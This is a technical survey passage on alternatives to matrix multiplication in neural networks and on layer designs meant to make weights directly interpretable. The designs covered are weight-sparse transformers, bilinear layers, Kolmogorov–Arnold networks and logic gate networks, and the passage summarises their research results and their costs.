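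Ternary training can also be slower because it needs more passes over the data. Ma and colleagues found this during finetuning, although their model tolerated larger learning rates than ordinary ones. Shiratsuchi and colleagues did reduce training time for a MatMul-free model by 9.9%, with comparable performance, by combining operations to move less data and by filling some matrices with random ternary values that were shared across layers and never trained. The untrained matrices reduce the number of weights to train, but the remaining weights still need the usual arithmetic.

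Logic networks can take far more computation to train than to run. Suppose a layer has 8,000 gates with two inputs each, and each input can connect to any of the 8,000 outputs of another layer. Training then adjusts 128 million connection weights, though the finished circuit keeps only 16,000 connections. During training, Mommen and colleagues use ordinary matrix products to compute each input as a weighted mixture of its possible sources.

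They also use matrix products to train the tables. A pair's probability is a product, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but its logarithm is a sum, log 0.9 + log 0.8. A matrix product can calculate these sums for a whole layer at once. On an NVIDIA processor, this version trained 1.26 times as fast as multiplying the probabilities directly for a one-layer network, and 3.6 times as fast for six layers.

Fojcik and colleagues' method depends even more on ordinary networks, because most of the learning happens through matrix multiplication before the tables are trained. Their best CIFAR-10 models come from a ResNet that had itself learned from four larger networks. Converting the 20-layer model then took another 4.6 hours on one graphics card. When they chose the tables' inputs at random instead of using the ResNet's weights to choose them, a smaller model's accuracy fell by 15.6 percentage points.

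Structured matrices are the clearest example of training with less compute, since having fewer entries reduces the work in all three matrix products. But they still use matrix multiplication, so they don't show that learning can do without it.

### The hardware lottery

These alternatives may perform poorly on graphics processors partly because the processors don't suit them. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. One of her examples is neural networks, whose main ideas existed for decades before graphics processors, originally designed for video games, made large networks practical.

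Alternatives to matrix multiplication now face a similar disadvantage, because current processors are built mainly for matrix products. Ma and colleagues note that graphics processors generally have no fast built-in support for multiplying ternary weights by 8-bit inputs. Processors also commonly multiply and then add in one instruction, so leaving out the multiplication saves no time. The MatMul-free model's slow generation on an H100 is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on a chip designed for it.

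The Loihi 2 estimates suggest that specialised chips might reverse the ranking. The evidence for lookup tables is stronger because it includes a working implementation. Fojcik and colleagues used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture and that consists largely of small lookup tables. A compact version of their network classified 189,000 CIFAR-10 images per second with 90.0% accuracy. The next fastest network they list reached 122,000 images per second with 90.9% accuracy, on a different FPGA.

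These examples show that small networks can run faster, but not that they can learn faster. A chip that holds every table of a network doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, but the whole network has to fit on it, and language models have billions of weights. The compact version has about 223,000 tables, while the full CIFAR-10 model has 6.4 million. Fojcik and colleagues have not tested their larger models on an FPGA.

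Large matrix multiplications also use each weight fetched from memory for many tokens, an advantage that doesn't depend on the history of chips. A chip built for other operations would have to match this reuse or avoid moving the weights at all. It would also be expensive to develop, and companies are unlikely to pay for it without evidence from large models, which is hard to get without the chip.

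Ternary weights seem to have the best chance of avoiding this problem. They already work in models with billions of weights, save memory on existing processors, and could run faster if chipmakers added one more number format to their matrix units. Logic gates would need a much larger change in hardware, and they don't yet have comparable results on language.

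## Layers whose weights can be read directly

Researchers often explain a trained network by training a second one, such as a sparse autoencoder. The second network only approximates the first, so a researcher may end up studying its quirks instead of the original model. Four designs might make the second network unnecessary: networks whose weights are almost all zero, layers that multiply the outputs of two linear maps, networks with a learned curve on every connection, and networks built from logic gates.

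An earlier design, softmax linear units (SoLU), only partly worked. It multiplies each neuron's value by a softmax over the whole layer, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. As a result, more neurons each responded to a single concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried many mixed features at low strength, and a later normalisation step, which rescales vectors to a standard size, could amplify those features again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one part.

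### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW updates the weights as usual.
2. The training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero.

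If the update produces weights of (0.50, −0.03, 0.20, −0.41) and the matrix can keep only half of them, the result is (0.50, 0, 0, −0.41). Training starts with dense matrices and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The design also allows only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

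A weight-sparse network leaves out the same connections for every token, whereas in a mixture of experts nearly all weights are nonzero and a router selects which ones to use. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network, so its role should be easier to trace.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer with a probability of about 86%, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. They compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges, the nonzero weights connecting two parts of a circuit.

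The string-closing circuit is small enough to describe completely. A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it promotes the matching quote.

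This takes 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them aren't used for this task. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. A high average means the list is nested inside another one.

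Averaging is a poor way to count because the result depends on the length of the text. In 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold between these values separates nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets in 200 tokens give an average of only 0.01, so the circuit would misclassify the nested list as flat.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, which failed on long nested lists as predicted. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above the list. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness on long lists. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers used the circuit to predict which inputs would cause errors.

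Researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a string or a set, was only partly interpretable. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without examples of the task.

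### Whether the circuits are really there

Searching for a small circuit can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three language tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller.

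Drori then tried a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason to expect the full model to do this, but deleting the right nodes left a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. A search that can delete any of thousands of nodes can apparently create a new behaviour from the nodes that remain.

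Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. On another task, Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences that mention a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those right.

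These searches set the deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao's team set them to their average values. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Normalisation also contributed to the problem. Deleting nodes shortens the vectors, and normalisation then scales up the remaining values, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger.

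The criticism applies to the search method and has little bearing on sparse training itself. It also seems to apply less to the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes in the complete model. A mechanism that existed only after parts of the model were deleted would be unlikely to do that.

Another problem is that counting edges favours sparse models. If two circuits have the same number of nodes, the one from the sparse model will usually have fewer edges, because most possible edges are missing throughout that model. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in image transformers after deleting 70% or 90% of their weights and retraining them to recover accuracy. The pruned models' circuits for recognising 100 classes of image had about a third (at 70%) and a ninth (at 90%) as many weights as the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0%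 of its nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

Some of the sixteenfold reduction may therefore come from the unit of counting. The unit probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. Zhang's models also kept far more of their weights and became sparse only after learning their task. A network may have to learn under a strict sparsity limit for its computation to get simpler.

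### Describing one weight at a time

Circuits explain a few chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead took a random sample of nonzero weights from the feedforward layers and asked when each one matters. Their method has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
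2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't.
4. Test the best rule again on ten pieces of new text.

Suppose the model's loss is 2.0000 normally and 2.0010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 2.0008, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that always holds would pass by recovering the whole effect.

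These are the percentages of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score on the new text was reliably high:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

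The difference between sparse and dense models grew as the test got stricter, so the rules for the dense models mostly described patterns that happened to occur in the first text. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters can be explained if zero weights are counted. This count is generous, because zero weights need no explanation and don't help explain the others. At least 85% of the weights that have an effect lack a robust description. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing it moved the pass rate by up to about 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

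The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it calculates then. Most of them test a single token or its neighbour, so they would miss a weight whose role depends on the meaning of a passage. The method may also underrate dense models, where a calculation can be spread over so many weights that each has a tiny effect.

### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Better hardware wouldn't eliminate all of the extra compute, because the gradients stay dense.

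As with ternary weights, the savings apply to only two of the three matrix products in training. The third still calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, because a zero weight might grow large enough to replace one that the training program now keeps. AdamW's running averages are also dense, so they take up as much memory as in an ordinary model of the same width.

Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but they have not found a way to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights on each token, roughly a thousand times as many. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post defending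 the approach, calls the inefficiency a "terrible cost" but argues that the approach makes it certain that the connections really are sparse.

One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao's team trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal vectors and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These experiments are preliminary, and they give up the advantage of reading a model's own weights directly, because the sparse model is now a second network trained to explain the dense one.

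### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without Swish, so each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, g and u, of its inputs. Sharkey (2023) proposed it in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* as nonlinear but much easier to analyse.

Take a neuron with g = x₁ + x₂ and u = x₁ − x₂. Its output is

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂² = x₁² − x₂²

For the input (3, 2), this is 5 × 1 = 5, or 9 − 4. The product contains no x₁x₂ term, although the weights of g and u suggest that the neuron mixes its two inputs. The neuron's output increases with the size of x₁ and decreases with the size of x₂.

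Eigenvectors expose this structure when it is harder to see. The four coefficients above form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, the two mixed coefficients can be replaced by their average, 0, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Here the eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. For any number of inputs, the output is

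λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

where the e's are eigenvectors of length 1 and the λ's their eigenvalues. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain nearly everything the output responds to. The same method works for a weighted sum of many neurons, because their matrices simply add up. With Swish, no fixed matrix would do. The neuron above would still give about 5 for (3, 2), but for (−3, −2) it would give 0.03 instead of 5.

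In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors were enough to capture interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also used the weights to craft adversarial examples, inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. The project's web page, *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), describes a circuit in a language model that reverses a signal for positive or negative sentiment when a signal for words such as "not" is also present.

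A product is a natural way to correct sentiment for negation. If s is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and n is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise, the correction is −s × n. But the eigenvectors of this product are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which each mix sentiment with negation, so a researcher still has to work out which concepts they combine.

Superposition can hide features from this method. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are at right angles, or can be chosen that way, but features in superposition are not. If an output adds the squares of the chess, French and cookery readings from the earlier example, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, its matrix has rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). Every direction is an eigenvector of that matrix, so the original three cannot be recovered from it.

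Bilinear layers seem to lose little performance. Pearce and colleagues call them competitive, and Sharkey says they do better than standard layers without gates. But current models have gates, and in Noam Shazeer's 2020 comparison of gated layers, the bilinear version did slightly worse than the Swish version. An earlier paper from Pearce's group, *Weight-Based Decomposition* (2024), reports that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, can be finetuned into a bilinear version, so developers may not have to train one from scratch.

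Depth is a larger obstacle. One bilinear layer multiplies two inputs together, two layers can multiply four, and ten can multiply 1,024. *Bilinear Decomposition*, an early version of the project page, says that the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, which limits the method to shallow models. Even one layer is large when written out in full. Its third-order tensor, a grid with one index for the output and two for the inputs, has about 69 billion numbers for vectors of 4,096 entries.

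More recent work avoids writing the grid out. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) makes attention polynomial too, so that the entire network is one large tensor, and stores it as a tree of small ones. Researchers can then compare two networks exactly from their weights. This helps them check whether training has changed what a network computes, but it doesn't describe the computation in words. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), interpretability is still among the least developed uses of tensors. Some of the new work, such as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), also returns to training a second model.

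Schug's linear neurons have a related property, since they become a single matrix once their scores are fixed. But a bilinear layer's tensor is the same for every input, so it also describes how the layer's response changes from one input to the next.

### Curves on the connections

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve to a number, and each node only adds up the results:

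y = ψ₁(v₁) + ψ₂(v₂) + …

Each curve ψ is a weighted sum of fixed, simple curves called B-splines, and training adjusts the weights. A single node can represent x₁² − x₂² by adding an upward parabola and a downward one, and a researcher can plot both and recognise the formula. A product such as x₁x₂ takes two layers. The first calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second squares both, subtracts one square from the other and divides by 4.

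Barez and colleagues report that researchers have used the curves to extract formulas, including known equations from physics. This is an advantage when a short formula exists and the network is small. It is weaker evidence that language models could be read this way, because nobody expects a short formula to predict the next word. Each curve is easy to plot, but a layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others would have 16.8 million of them. After the first layer, each curve's input is a sum of other curves' outputs, and the design doesn't prevent that sum from mixing several concepts.

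KANs also look less impressive in fairer comparisons. In 2024, Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or FLOPs. The ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and sound, while KANs did better at fitting formulas. Ordinary networks with learned spline curves matched KANs on formulas too. These results concern accuracy, so a KAN could still be worth using for its readable curves. But Barez and colleagues say KANs take more compute to train and that nobody has convincingly shown them to work at the scale of large language models.

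### Exact but not understood

A trained logic gate network is an ordinary digital circuit, so it has no rounding errors and every operation in it has an exact definition. Engineers already have programs that prove statements about such circuits. For example, the circuit

(a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b)

always returns a. A program can prove this by checking the four possible inputs, so b can never affect the output. For an image of 784 black or white pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and the program has to reason about the gates instead of trying every case. This sometimes works for large circuits, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially.

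A proof also needs a precise statement to prove, such as "Changing any three pixels of this image never changes the answer". "The network recognises dogs for sensible reasons" is too vague to prove, and a list of the network's gates doesn't define "sensible reasons".

The original design connects its gates at random, so neighbouring gates may have unrelated functions. The 2024 network for small photographs has 61 million gates. Looking at each one for a second would take almost two years without a break, and would show which operation each gate performs, such as "gate 40,312 is an XOR", but not what the gates do together.

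Smaller networks with learned connections are more promising. The one-layer network from Mommen and colleagues recognises handwritten digits with 8,000 gates, 800 for each digit. Each gate takes two bits of the image as input, and its output counts as a vote, so a researcher could draw a map of the votes for each digit. This is possible because the network has only one layer. Harder tasks have needed many more gates.

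Anyone who has a dense model's weights can calculate exactly what each neuron does on any input. But dense models lack a short description of each neuron's behavior that holds over many inputs, and gates don't guarantee one.

### Comparing the four designs

| Layer | Cost | Largest scale | How much people can explain | Use of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute at equal ability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Robust rules for 10% to 15% of sampled nonzero weights, and a few whole circuits | Predicting errors, and steering a dense model through bridges |
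| Bilinear | Similar compute and slightly worse predictions | 1.1 billion weights, by finetuning | Main directions in single layers, and some small circuits | Crafting adversarial examples |
| KAN | More compute to train | Not established for large language models | Whole formulas in small scientific problems | Recovering known equations |
| Logic gates | Expensive to train, cheap to run on suitable chips | 61 million gates, on images | Every operation, but few of their purposes | Proofs are possible in principle |

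The experiments with the largest models did not produce the clearest explanations. Nobody has shown that a bilinear model the size of TinyLlama contains a circuit as complete as the string-closing one. Bilinear layers are still the easiest of the four to adopt, because they need little extra compute and run well on existing processors. Sparse weights have given the most detailed explanations so far, but they need too much compute to be used in large models.

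People have rarely used these explanations to change what a model does. Predicting that long lists will confuse a model helps people avoid the error but doesn't correct it. The bridge experiments did change a model's answers, but only on two very simple tasks. By comparison, SGTM removed most of a model's knowledge of biology without anyone reading its weights.

The advantage over ordinary networks may also be smaller than it looks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) traces circuits directly through the feedforward neurons of ordinary language models, and reports that these circuits are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. If this holds up, researchers can often keep the standard layer and do without the sparse autoencoder, and a new kind of layer would have to produce clearer circuits than these to be worth adopting.
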